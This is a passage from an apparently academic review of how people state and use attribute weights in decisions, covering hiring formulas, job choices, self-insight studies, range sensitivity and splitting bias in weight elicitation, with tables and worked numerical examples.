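The result concerns only how the psychologists combined their ratings on the seven dimensions. The random composites used the same ratings, so they kept any skill the psychologists had in observing candidates. Random weights are also less crude than they sound, because they can give nearly the same results as equal weights. If the seven ratings correlated .5 with each other, composites from a typical set of these random weights would correlate about .98 with equally weighted ones. The comparison may also have been biased against the psychologists. If the companies hired mainly people with high overall ratings, those ratings would vary less among the people whom supervisors later assessed, which would lower their correlation with performance more than it lowered the random composites' correlations.

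If inconsistency is the main problem, a person could avoid it by stating weights once and letting a formula apply them. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions*, tested this with 269 people who had made hiring decisions. Each person predicted the performance of 40 applicants from tests of mental ability and conscientiousness and a rating from an unstructured interview. One group relied on their own judgment. A second group assigned percentage weights to the three scores, and a formula used those weights to make the predictions. A third group saw a ready-made formula's predictions and could adjust them, while a fourth had to accept them.

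| Procedure | Average correlation with performance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | .16 | .11 to .21 |
| Adjusting the ready-made formula's predictions | .28 | .25 to .30 |
| Formula with the person's own weights | .31 | .30 to .32 |
| Ready-made formula | .36 | – |

People who stated their own weights achieved three quarters of the ready-made formula's improvement over unaided judgment. They also did better than people who started with the formula's predictions and changed them, so it seems safer to let managers choose the weights than to let them correct individual predictions. Accuracy varied much less among people who stated weights than among those who used unaided judgment, as expected from the flat maximum.

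It is less clear how much the managers knew about the weights. If the ready-made formula used the best possible weights, the average matching index for the managers' weights was about .31/.36, or .86. That is probably better than random weights would have done with three attributes, but the reported comparison doesn't include equal weights, which might have done as well or better. The experiment supports letting a formula apply people's weights, but it doesn't show that asking for those weights was better than making all three equal.

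Asking managers for their weights may still have a practical use, because a slightly worse formula that they use will predict better than an ideal one they ignore. Employers rarely use formulas, and one explanation is that managers fear others will think less of them for relying on one. People who kept some control expected others to see them as more competent and more in charge of the decision than did people who had to follow the ready-made formula. They were also somewhat more willing to use the procedure, although the interval for that difference reached zero. In *Implementing evidence-based assessment and selection in organizations*, Neumann, Niessen and Meijer review other attempts to encourage better selection methods and identify training and autonomy in designing the methods as promising.

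### Jobs that people took

In 1971 Huber, Daneshgar and Ford tested stated weights against the jobs applicants took. They scored the available jobs on five attributes, including salary, and combined the scores using two sets of weights for each applicant. The applicant stated one set, and the other came from a regression on the applicant's overall evaluations of jobs. John and Edwards report how often each set gave the highest score to the job the applicant took.

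| Applicants | Stated weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|
| 15 experienced | 10 | 7 |
| 15 inexperienced | 8 | 2 |
| All 30 | 18 | 9 |

When the job taken did not come first, it still generally ranked much higher with the stated weights. The difference in the counts may not be entirely reliable. The same 30 people supplied both columns, so a difference this large would arise by chance between about 0.4% and 9% of the time, depending on how often the two sets of weights were right about the same person.

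Huber and his colleagues pointed out several other sources of error. They considered only jobs that the applicant found acceptable, and they had to estimate most salaries from published scales. Some jobs went to other people before the applicant could get an interview, and some applicants probably interviewed badly for the jobs they wanted most. Features outside the five attributes must have decided some choices, and the interviews themselves may have changed what applicants wanted. Most of these problems would make both sets of weights look worse, so they do not obviously explain why stated weights did better. John and Edwards nevertheless suspect that part of the advantage arose because such problems affect stated and regression weights differently.

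Sampling error offers a simpler explanation. Regression weights can be right on average and still be far off for a particular person, because they pick up accidents in a limited number of evaluations. Stated weights may be systematically wrong, but they do not get worse when there are few evaluations to analyze. Suppose there are k uncorrelated, standardized attributes with a normal distribution, and that the best weights leave a share σ² of the criterion's variance unexplained. Using regression weights estimated from n cases to predict new ones then costs, on average,

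expected loss = kσ² / (n − k − 2)

where the loss is a share of the criterion's variance. For fixed weights, the loss is the sum of the squared differences between those weights and the true ones.

Suppose five attributes have true regression weights of .50, .40, .30, .20 and .10, and together explain 55% of the variance. A person might put them in the right order but weight them too evenly, at .40, .35, .30, .25 and .20 in the same units. Equal weights would be .30 each.

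| Number of cases | Loss with regression weights | Loss with stated weights | Loss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | .173 | .025 | .100 |
| 30 | .098 | .025 | .100 |
| 50 | .052 | .025 | .100 |
| 100 | .024 | .025 | .100 |
| 200 | .012 | .025 | .100 |

The regression needs about 30 cases to beat equal weights and nearly 100 to beat the person's rough but well-ordered weights, and few applicants will evaluate a hundred jobs for a researcher. Positive correlations between the attributes would reduce the loss from errors in the person's weights, and negative correlations would increase it. Neither would change the regression's expected loss, as long as the unexplained variance stayed the same.

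The formula may also help explain the results for inexperienced applicants. Regression weights had seven successes in the experienced group but only two in the inexperienced group, while stated weights had ten and eight. If people who knew less about the job market evaluated jobs less consistently, σ² would be larger for them and their regression weights would be less accurate, but their stated weights would not depend on those evaluations. With 15 people in each group, though, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

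The stated weights did better than the regression weights, but this does not mean they were accurate. Regression weights predict poorly when they are fitted to few cases, and the counts do not show how often equal weights would have picked the right job.

An accepted job also doesn't show which weights were correct for the applicant. John and Edwards defend it as a better standard than a rating on paper because people had to live with the job they took. They therefore probably chose seriously, but a serious choice can still be a mistake. Someone who puts too much weight on salary may say so, take the best-paid job and regret it within a year, and that choice would count in the study as a success for stated weights. To find out whether the weights served applicants well, researchers would have needed to ask them later how satisfied they were, and even then could not have observed how the jobs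 they turned down would have worked out.

Stating weights might also affect the choice. An applicant who has told a researcher that salary matters most may give it more attention when the offers arrive, or may want to act consistently with that answer. The stated weights would then correctly predict which job the applicant chose, even if the applicant had no settled preference before the researcher asked.

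## Whether people can report the weights behind their own choices

Psychologists have disagreed for more than fifty years about how much self-insight people have, meaning how closely their stated weights match the weights fitted to their own judgments. A job applicant who says salary matters most may be describing how she chooses, or giving the answer people usually give about jobs.

### The case against self-insight

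The serious discrepancies that Slovic and Lichtenstein reported in 1971 came mostly from studies of clinicians and stockbrokers. In David Summers's 1970 study of economic forecasts, the discrepancy was that people said they used far more attributes than had statistically significant weights in their forecasts. But a significance test on a limited number of judgments can easily miss a small weight, so someone who accurately reported giving an attribute a twentieth of the weight could look mistaken.

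*Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, by Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, provides the best-known evidence. The business students in the study stated weights that matched their evaluations much better than the stockbrokers' did (.79 against .34). Slovic suggested that the students had learned the task recently and still thought about each step, while the brokers evaluated companies more or less automatically. If he was right, experience makes people worse at explaining their judgments, so the weights experts state may be less reliable.

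The evidence for this is thin. With only eight features, the 95% confidence interval for the brokers' correlation runs from about −.48 to .84, and the students' from .19 to .96. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in four. Both correlations are also based on group averages, which can agree even when individuals misreport their weights, because individual errors can cancel out. Slovic and colleagues told readers to treat the experiment as an illustration of a method, not a finished investigation.

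A study of job applicants seemed to show a similar effect of experience. Huber, Daneshgar and Ford recorded which jobs the applicants took and measured how well composites fitted their own evaluations of jobs. The table gives the average correlations, with those for regression weights adjusted for overfitting.

| Applicants | Stated weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | .62 | .80 |
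| Inexperienced | .67 | .41 |

Stated weights fitted experienced and inexperienced applicants about equally well, while the regression did much worse with the inexperienced ones. John and Edwards took this as support for the idea that less experienced people may report their weights better. Another explanation is that the inexperienced applicants' evaluations may have been harder to model.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued much more broadly that people explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly cause it, using theories they share with other people, rather than by looking back at how they made it. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may have asked herself why people generally enjoy parties, and then checked that no one she strongly disliked was there. On this view, people's explanations are correct only when the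 shared theory happens to fit the case.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the idea by having women read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis center. They varied five facts: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged the applicant's intelligence, likability, sympathy and flexibility, and then reported how the facts had influenced each judgment. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own judgments.

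| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Likability | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows that academic success should count, and the outsiders were just as accurate (.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of someone who knows just the general situation.

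They applied the same reasoning to stated weights. They noted that almost all the studies in Slovic and Lichtenstein's review had found at least some agreement between stated and statistical weights, and called this nearly the only evidence they could find that people report such influences accurately. But clinicians and stockbrokers learn formal rules about what should count, so they could have stated reasonable weights before making any judgments.

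### What the early experiments could not show

Each correlation in the table rests on five facts about one applicant. With so few points, a correlation of .14 is compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −.85 to .91 if readers judged other facts. Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report, and that several of their studies used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of the crisis center study found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own reasons.

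Another weakness of the design is that each woman read only one version of the file, so neither she nor the researchers could see how she would have rated the same applicant without the spilled coffee. The researchers calculated the effect of the coffee by comparing groups of readers, which gives an average but doesn't show the effect on any one person. A reader who marked the applicant down for her clumsiness, and reported doing so, would count as wrong if most other readers found it endearing.

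Milton Blood's 1971 survey asked 380 clerical workers to rank five aspects of a job by importance and to rate their satisfaction with each aspect and with their job as a whole. Blood found no relationship between the rankings and the statistical weights. But each worker described only one job, so Blood had to fit the weights across workers, and John and Edwards point out that the same satisfaction rating may mean different things to different workers. A researcher needs many judgments from the same person to learn whether she knows her own weights.

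Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose judgments that earlier research had shown to have implausible causes, and they acknowledged that their studies could not prove that people are never accurate. Many of their examples involve influences that few people would think to mention, such as where a pair of stockings lay on a table. In a weighting study, by contrast, the attributes are in plain view and the researcher asks about each one by name. A shopper who doesn't realize that position affected her choice may still know that she cares more about knit than sheerness.

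### Seven ways of asking

In 1975, Cook and Stewart asked people to evaluate applicants for financial aid, described by three attributes, and applicants to graduate school, described by seven. They used seven methods to collect stated weights and measured how well each set of weights reproduced the person's own evaluations. The table shows the average share of variance explained, as John and Edwards report it. The regression figures include a correction for overfitting.

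| Weights | Three attributes | Seven attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | .80 | .66 |
| Stated (average of seven methods) | .74 | .53 |
| Equal | .62 | .39 |

These results are more informative than those of most early studies because they include a row for equal weights. People's stated weights achieved about two thirds of the regression's improvement over equal weights with three attributes, and about half with seven. People therefore knew more about their own policies than the direction in which each attribute counted. The figures imply that composites from the stated weights correlated about .96 with the regression composites with three attributes and .90 with seven, compared with .88 and .77 for equal weights.

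How people were asked for their weights made little difference, although dividing 100 points did slightly better than the other methods in both tasks. The number of attributes mattered more. In another study, four people evaluated apartments on fourteen attributes, and composites built from their separate judgments correlated between .49 and .82 with their overall evaluations. People may also evaluate options less consistently when there are more attributes, so weaker correlations don't necessarily mean that they know less about complicated policies. Regression did worse with seven attributes too.

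A person may also know her policy but struggle to express it in numbers. Reilly and Doherty avoided this problem by showing people a set of policies, inferred by regression from different people's judgments, and asking them to pick out their own. Many could, which suggests that comparing stated weights with statistical ones misses some of what people know. But the difficulty of the task depends on the other policies in the set. If only one renter in the group puts commuting time first, she can find her policy from that fact alone, and her success doesn't show whether she could rank her other attributes.

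In 1995 Harte and Koele compared self-reports and regression with process tracing, in which researchers track what people look at or talk about while they decide. Process tracing provides more evidence when stated and regression weights disagree, but it does not show for certain which are right, because a person can study an attribute for a long time and then decide that it hardly matters.

### A hundred choices between homes

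Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested self-insight with many more people and a more flexible model of how they choose. Their five main studies included 1,144 people in the United States, of whom 723 made choices and 421 observed someone else's. The choosers picked between hypothetical homes to rent in two studies and between real films in a third. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options with nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. In the film study, people had to watch the trailer of one of the films they chose, so their choices had a small real consequence.

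Before they started, the researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had cared about at all, and named the one they had used most. They also reported which way each attribute had counted and which of three shortcuts they had used:

- choosing on a single attribute
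- giving equal weight to every attribute they considered
- noticing only which option was better on each attribute, and ignoring by how much

These shortcuts combine into five simplified rules, and the ordinary weighted sum is a sixth. Morris and colleagues fitted all six rules to each person's choices. They averaged the resulting weights according to how probable each rule was, and combined the person's three kinds of answer in the same way. On simulated choosers, the method recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the correct shortcuts more than 80% of the time. Only 40% of the real choosers used the ordinary weighted sum.

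| Measure | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| The same, using only each person's top three attributes | .71 | .80 | .42 |
| People who identified their whole rule correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

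About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. Someone who used one attribute would get a correlation of 1.0 for naming it correctly and −.13 for naming the wrong one. The averages imply that roughly nine in ten of these single-attribute users named the right one. Naming the only attribute you used is an easy form of self-insight, but it doesn't explain the whole result, since the correlations fell only slightly when the researchers left out the single-attribute users.

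People could also score well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored. The third row therefore includes only the attributes that mattered most to each person. The correlations remained high for homes but were more modest for films. Each person's correlation is very noisy because it is based on just three attributes, so only the average means much.

Morris and colleagues also report that stated weights differed from fitted ones by an average of .12 or .13 for homes and .21 for films, on a scale from −1 to 1. They call this exceptional accuracy, but the average error can be low even when the stated weights are badly wrong. If someone chose only by size and claimed to have chosen only by kitchen quality, two of her nine weights would be off by 1 and the other seven would be exactly right, for an average error of .22.

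People knew less about their rule than about their weights. Those who used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report using it as those who did not. Most people got some part of their rule wrong, though the share who got all of it right was well above the 17% expected from guessing. John and von Winterfeldt had similar trouble identifying the form of the rules they taught. An analyst can therefore put more trust in someone's account of which attributes counted than in their account of how they combined them.

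### Strangers and experts

To apply Nisbett and Wilson's test, the researchers paired other participants with people who had already made their choices. These observers saw all 100 pairs of options and, for each, had to click the option the original person had chosen. They then reported that person's weights and rule, and earned more money for greater accuracy. The original choosers had no such incentive.

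The observers' reports correlated about .63 with the fitted weights for homes and .32 for films, compared with .80 and .57 for the people who had made the choices. The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to identify the whole rule correctly. This test is harder than Nisbett and Bellows's because their outsiders had read only a summary of the situation, while these observers had seen every choice. People therefore know something about their own weights that others cannot easily work out from watching them choose or from general beliefs about homes and films.

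However, people may already have this knowledge before they choose, rather than gaining it through introspection. A renter might remember how she chose her last apartment, or know that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues think prior knowledge is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, race and other demographics. The evidence about resemblance is weak, since two people of the same age and background can easily want different things in a home. The source of the knowledge matters little to someone who only wants to use the weights.

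Specialists underestimated how well people know their weights. The researchers described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation between stated and fitted weights. Their average prediction was .44. Only three of them predicted .80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty gave the lowest predictions, averaging .32. The scientists were more accurate about how many people would identify their whole rule correctly, predicting 36% on average, almost exactly the true figure.

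The accuracy of people's reported weights varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Differences in how well people understood the questions, the rules they used and how well the models fitted explained at most about a quarter of this variation. Reasoning ability, performance on an attention test and people's own ratings of their insight did not reliably predict who would be accurate, so an analyst cannot rely on those ratings to decide whose reported weights to trust.

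### Why older studies may have understated insight

Morris and colleagues argue that earlier researchers misjudged people's self-insight by assuming that everyone adds up all the attributes. Suppose a renter counts how many attributes favor each home and ignores the size of the differences. She correctly reports that commuting time and kitchen quality mattered equally. But if the homes typically differ twice as much in commuting time as in kitchen quality, on the same 100-point scale, a regression on the points will give commuting time half as much weight per point, and her report will appear to be wrong.

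Early evidence suggested that people do not simply add up the effects of separate pieces of information. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, studied two stockbrokers and found that the effect of one piece of information on each broker's judgments often depended on the others. A broker who judges this way has no single weight to report for a feature, and neither did the students who learned diamond rules with interactions.

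It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement this explains. Even with the more flexible model, the film results are not far above what the decision scientists expected for homes. Morris and colleagues report that other ways of analyzing the weights gave qualitatively similar results, which suggests that the choice of model was not the only reason for the high correlations.

Sampling error in the fitted weights is another likely reason. Suppose a person's judgments follow the five weights from the earlier regression example (.50, .40, .30, .20 and .10), and she reports them exactly. On average, her reported weights would correlate only about .75 with weights fitted to 30 of her judgments, and about .92 with weights fitted to 100. In a study with few judgments per person, someone with perfect self-insight would therefore seem to have only fairly good insight.

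In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) dealt with this noise differently. They asked each of 239 people to make only 14 choices, each among three homes with six attributes, and used the whole group's choices to make each person's estimates less noisy. Participants then divided 100% among the attributes according to how much they thought each had influenced their choices. They repeated both tasks with new homes a day or two later.

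For each attribute, the researchers correlated stated and fitted weights across people, and the average correlation was .54 on the first day and .53 on the second. These correlations show whether people who claim to care unusually much about size really do. The .80 for homes came from correlations within each person, which show whether someone knows that size matters more to her than the kitchen. If everyone gave the same conventional answer, the correlations within people could still be high, but those across people would be zero. The .54 is therefore further evidence against the view that people merely repeat shared theories.

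The .54 correlation between stated and fitted weights probably also understates what people know, because unreliable measurement lowers correlations. Stated weights from the two days correlated .76 on average, but fitted weights correlated only .47. The standard correction for unreliability would raise .54 to about .90, but this overcorrects because it treats real changes in how people chose as measurement error. Cash and Oppenheimer estimated that the fitted weights would have correlated .75 across days if everyone had chosen consistently, which gives a corrected correlation of about .72.

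The repeated sessions also allowed a fairer comparison of the two kinds of weights. The table shows how often weights from the first day identified the home that a person chose. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Weights from the first day | Choices on the first day | Choices on the second day |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 92.9% | 83.6% |
| Stated | 82.4% | 81.5% |

Fitted weights have a large advantage over stated weights on the choices used to fit them, but that advantage almost disappeared on new choices. Many early studies made only the first comparison. The researchers did help the stated weights somewhat by using people's choices to work out which levels of each attribute they preferred. Equal weights might also have predicted many of these choices. Still, a sophisticated statistical model fitted to 14 choices predicted people's next choices only slightly better than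 their own estimates did.

### The limits of knowing one's own policy

These experiments probably show self-insight under favorable conditions. Participants saw nine scores for each home in a table, which people choosing real homes don't get, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when it isn't spelled out. The instruction to pay attention may also have helped, and the long series of similar, low-stakes choices could have encouraged people to adopt a simple rule that was easy to report. But people who considered several attributes were also accurate, and errors in the fitted models would have made everyone look less accurate than they were.

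People may also have reasons to avoid knowing or admitting their weights. An employer who favors applicants of one race may avoid noticing it or may lie about it, and neither the home study nor the film study tests such cases. The high correlations support asking people how much they care about size and price, but they are little evidence that a hiring committee would report its prejudices.

When people report their weights accurately, others can act on the answer. Cash and Oppenheimer give the example of a car buyer who misreports hers. She tells a salesman that she wants to drive off-road when she cares most about fuel economy, and ends up with high fuel bills. In their third study, people who did better on some of the measures of self-knowledge were also happier with their choices. This evidence is only suggestive, because careful thinkers may both know their weights better and choose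 better. An accurate report can also expose a mistake. If a loan officer says that he gives weight to marital status, his manager can tell him to stop.

But an accurate report can also describe a bad policy, as the car dealer's did. About half of the people who chose between homes used only one of the nine attributes, and those who correctly named the one they used got a perfect score. Some may have used only that attribute because nothing else mattered to them. Others may have done so to save effort over a hundred choices, at the risk of choosing a large home next to a busy road.

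## How the wording and scale of the question change the answer

Even someone who knows exactly how she trades one attribute against another can state a misleading weight, because a weight has no meaning without the range of its attribute. Suppose a job seeker gives 2 points to each extra 1,000 euros of yearly pay and 1 point to each minute saved on her commute. If her offers differ by up to 10,000 euros and 20 minutes, each range is worth 20 points, so each attribute should get a weight of .50. If the best-paid job drops out and the pay range shrinks to 5,000 euros, that range is worth only 10 points, while the commute range is still worth 20. The weights should then be one third for pay and two thirds for commuting, although she still thinks 1,000 euros is worth two minutes.

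In symbols, if cᵢ is the value of one unit of attribute i and rᵢ is its range, the weight is

wᵢ = cᵢrᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼrⱼ

The rule follows from how analysts score options. They usually score the worst available level of each attribute 0 and the best 100, so when the pay range halves, each euro changes the pay score twice as much. If the analyst keeps the old weights of .50, 1,000 euros will count for as much as four minutes.

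This mistake can lead to a bad choice. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the example of a buyer who assigns a weight of .7 to price and .1 each to fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. When each attribute is scored from 0 to 10, the cheapest car gets a composite of 7 and the most expensive gets 3. The buyer therefore chooses the cheapest car and saves $200, even though the most expensive one is the best of the three on everything except price.

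### How far people adjust

In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) asked students to weight six attributes of apartments and six of sites for natural gas plants. They then changed the range of one attribute in each problem and asked for the weights again. They told the students to take ranges into account, but only one of the 40 revised weights was correct, and only 19 moved in the right direction. When the range of yearly break-ins near the apartments grew, the average weight on break-ins stayed at .21, although it should have risen to .29.

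In a second experiment, they simplified the problem to cars with two attributes, mileage and weight in pounds. They told students that mileage was twice as important as weight, and that the mileage of every car then doubled, from 10–30 to 20–60 miles per gallon. By the formula, mileage should become four times as important. Of the 34 students asked whether the importance numbers should change, 24 said no and five gave the correct numbers. A second group of 35 had to change the numbers. Of the 21 who did so and gave usable answers, 14 moved them in the wrong direction.

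Some of those 14 may have had a good reason for their answer. The formula assumes that each extra mile per gallon is equally valuable, but going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons every 100 miles, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. A driver who cares about fuel costs should therefore give mileage less weight after the change. The students who wanted no change would be wrong whether mileage is valued by miles per gallon or by fuel saved.

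In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber measured how much people adjust their weights when an attribute's range changes. Their index is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. According to Monat, it ranged from .17 to .75 and averaged .34. People adjusted too little whether they stated ratios directly or the researchers inferred their weights by regression, although the shortfall was smaller with regression.

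The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes one of the tasks, in which people weighted a job's starting salary, from $25,000 to $35,000, against its vacation days. The vacation range was either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25. Doubling it should have doubled the weight on vacation relative to salary, if every day was worth the same. Monat gives these values of the index for Fischer's methods:

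| Method | Index (full adjustment = 1) |
|---|---|
| Direct importance | .12 |
| Swing weighting | .62 |
| Trade-offs | .63 to .78 |

Fischer's explanation is that people notice the range when a question makes them compare a change on one attribute with a change on another. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, supports this. Swing and trade-off weights responded more to the range than direct ratios or weights from the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which people compare attributes two at a time. But trade-off questions have their own bias. Fischer found that they gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did.

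The same insensitivity appears when people put a price on safety. Baron cites a 1995 study in which people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that reduced the risk of injury three times as much. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney calls ignoring the range "the most common critical mistake".

However, "no range effect" is sometimes the right result. Monat's list of failures includes experiments by Jane Beattie and Baron in which the range usually made no difference. By Baron's account, people in these experiments rated options overall, and the researchers calculated how much of one attribute made up for a change in another. That rate should not depend on the range, just as 1,000 euros remained worth two minutes to the job seeker, so finding no effect was correct.

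### Importance in general and importance here

People may resist changing their weights for a particular set of options because "importance" usually has a more general meaning. A job seeker can say, before she has any offers, that pay matters most to her. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people who answer this way imagine a plausible set of options and see no reason to change their answer for one unusual set.

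In 1990 William Goldstein tested whether people judge an attribute's importance in general or within a given set of options. He asked graduate students about their preferences among apartments, with a wide range of rents in some sets and a narrow range in others. Monat reports that the students' weights changed with the range, and that Goldstein concluded people don't judge importance only in general. But Goldstein didn't calculate whether the weights changed enough, so his result fits the others if people consider the options in front of them, but not enough.

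Monat's remedy is to accept general importance weights and change the scale. The person names an excellent price and a terrible one from experience, and the analyst scores the actual prices between those limits. Monat tried this with 42 people and three cars whose prices were within 1% of each other. Six people's composite scores ranked the cheapest car above the middle one when the method used swing weights and scales based only on the three cars, but nobody's did with general importance weights and the wider scales.

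Monat treats those six rankings as errors, which is debatable. The cheapest car cost $100 less and was worse by one mile per gallon and one point of style, and a buyer could reasonably prefer to save the $100. The wider scales also depend on what each person imagines, and the "terrible" prices people named ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. If two buyers give price the same weight and call $18,000 excellent, but one calls $31,000 terrible and the other $60,000, a dollar counts more than three times as much for the first buyer. Von Nitzsch and Weber had already found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights for stated ranges, though Monat objects that they never asked people where those intuitive ranges ended.

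### Splitting an attribute

An attribute's weight can also depend on how many parts the analyst divides it into. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives described by a total of three to six attributes. Objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. The effect occurred with several methods but was somewhat smaller when the weights came from overall judgments of options. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelled-out attributes get more weight because they are more noticeable and come to mind more easily.

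*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers another explanation, that people start from equal weights and don't adjust them enough. Suppose a job seeker's true weights are .60 for pay and .40 for commuting, but she moves only halfway from equal weights toward them. She will state .55 and .45. If the questionnaire splits commuting into travel time, fares and reliability, she starts from .25 for each of the four attributes and ends with .43 for pay and a total of .57 for commuting, so commuting now outweighs pay. An analyst who knew how far people typically move could correct for this, which is the purpose of the paper's model.

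In the experiment reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, splitting an attribute sometimes lowered its total weight. If people only started from equal weights and adjusted too little, splitting would always raise it. Earlier researchers could have missed the decreases because they relied on group averages. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averages tend towards equal weights and may not match any individual's weights.

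When weights are calculated from rankings, splitting an attribute can raise or lower its total weight, even if the person's views stay the same. Suppose someone's true weights are .40 for pay, .32 for commuting and .28 for holidays. Her rank-sum weights would be .50, .33 and .17. If the analyst splits pay into salary, worth .21, and bonus, worth .19, commuting and holidays rank first and second. Their rank-sum weights become .40 and .30, and pay's total falls from .50 to .30. Splitting holidays into two equal parts, with pay left whole, would raise the total for holidays from .17 to .30.

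This matters for other methods too if people's numbers mainly express an order, as Pöyhönen (1998) argues in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*. When a method gives the least important of four attributes 10 points, a person might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. When it gives the most important one 100, the same person might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. Both answers rank the attributes the same way, but the top attribute gets .50 of the total weight in the first case and .29 in the second.

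Verbal scales have a similar problem. In the analytic hierarchy process, people can describe one attribute as "strongly more important" than another, which the usual scale converts to a ratio of 5. Pöyhönen and colleagues tried another scale that converts the phrase to 2.33. People chose the phrase about equally often with both scales, in 22% of comparisons with the usual one and 18% with the other. With two attributes, the same words would thus give the more important one a weight of .83 or .70, depending on which scale the analyst chose.

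### Which method does best

Comparisons of the methods have reached different conclusions about which is best, largely because researchers have used different tests. In *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* (1982), Schoemaker and Waid had 70 people evaluate college applicants by their verbal and quantitative test scores, school grades and extracurricular activities. They obtained each person's weights in five ways and used each set to predict that person's preferences in 20 pairs of applicants. In *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods* (2000), Bottomley, Doyle and Green asked people for weights twice and calculated how often both sets would lead to the same choice among simulated options. The nuclear waste study, *Comparison of weighting judgments in multiattribute utility measurement*, applied three tests to its four methods.

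| Test | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting preferences between applicants (Schoemaker and Waid) | Regression, trade-offs, paired comparisons and dividing 100 points, all about equal | Equal weights |
| Same choice on retest (Bottomley and colleagues) | Rating each attribute separately (88%) | Dividing points (74%) |
| Consistent answers within a method (nuclear waste) | Ratio judgments, swing weighting | Trade-offs |
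| Agreement with the other methods (nuclear waste) | Ratio judgments, swing weighting | Pricing out |
| Agreement with government managers' weights (nuclear waste) | Pricing out | Ratio judgments, swing weighting |

The first row is good evidence that people's weights contain real information, because equal weights predicted clearly worse. Equal weights had often done well in studies that predicted outcomes such as grades, but Schoemaker and Waid were predicting each person's own preferences, and someone who cares mostly about grades will not choose as if all four attributes mattered equally. People in the study also tended to distrust the methods they found difficult, which is a practical problem for trade-offs.

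The retest result does not show that ratings are more accurate. A person who rated every attribute 90 on both occasions would always choose the same option, but we could not learn her priorities from those ratings. Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, note that people who rate attributes separately tend to call them all important. Dividing points forces people to distinguish between attributes, and some of these distinctions will change from one day to the next.

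The result for pricing out is also doubtful. *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task* (Huber, Ariely and Fischer, 2002) reports that in the nuclear waste study, pricing out made price about ten times as important as the other methods did. If the managers' weights also came from questions about money, they could have matched the pricing-out weights because both had the same bias.

### Rating, choosing and equating

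Weights inferred from overall judgments also depend on the task. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) found that the most important attribute counts for more when people choose between two options than when they adjust one option until it is as good as the other, a pattern called the prominence effect. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found that when people rate options, the attribute's weight falls between its weights in those two tasks. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes the effect to the goal of the task, because people give more weight to the most important attribute when they need to tell options apart than when they need to make them equal.

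Huber and colleagues tested whether such differences persist when people already know the right weights. In one of their two studies, 80 business students imagined working for a company that sells ski trips. Bar charts that stayed visible throughout showed how much the company valued price, slope quality, snow, travel time and nightlife, so the students didn't have to learn the weights or examine their own preferences. They rated single trips, chose among three, and filled in the price that would make two trips equally good. More accurate answers earned them more money.

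Each task still distorted the answers. The students gave too much weight to bad attribute levels when they rated trips, and even more when they chose. When they filled in a missing value, they greatly overweighted the attribute they were filling in, but there was little other distortion. So some disagreement between stated and fitted weights may arise when people apply their weights, even if they know them perfectly.

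One of Baron's experiments shows a similar pattern with people's own values. He asked 53 people about buying a CD player or a television, and used two kinds of question to calculate what an hour of travel was worth to them.

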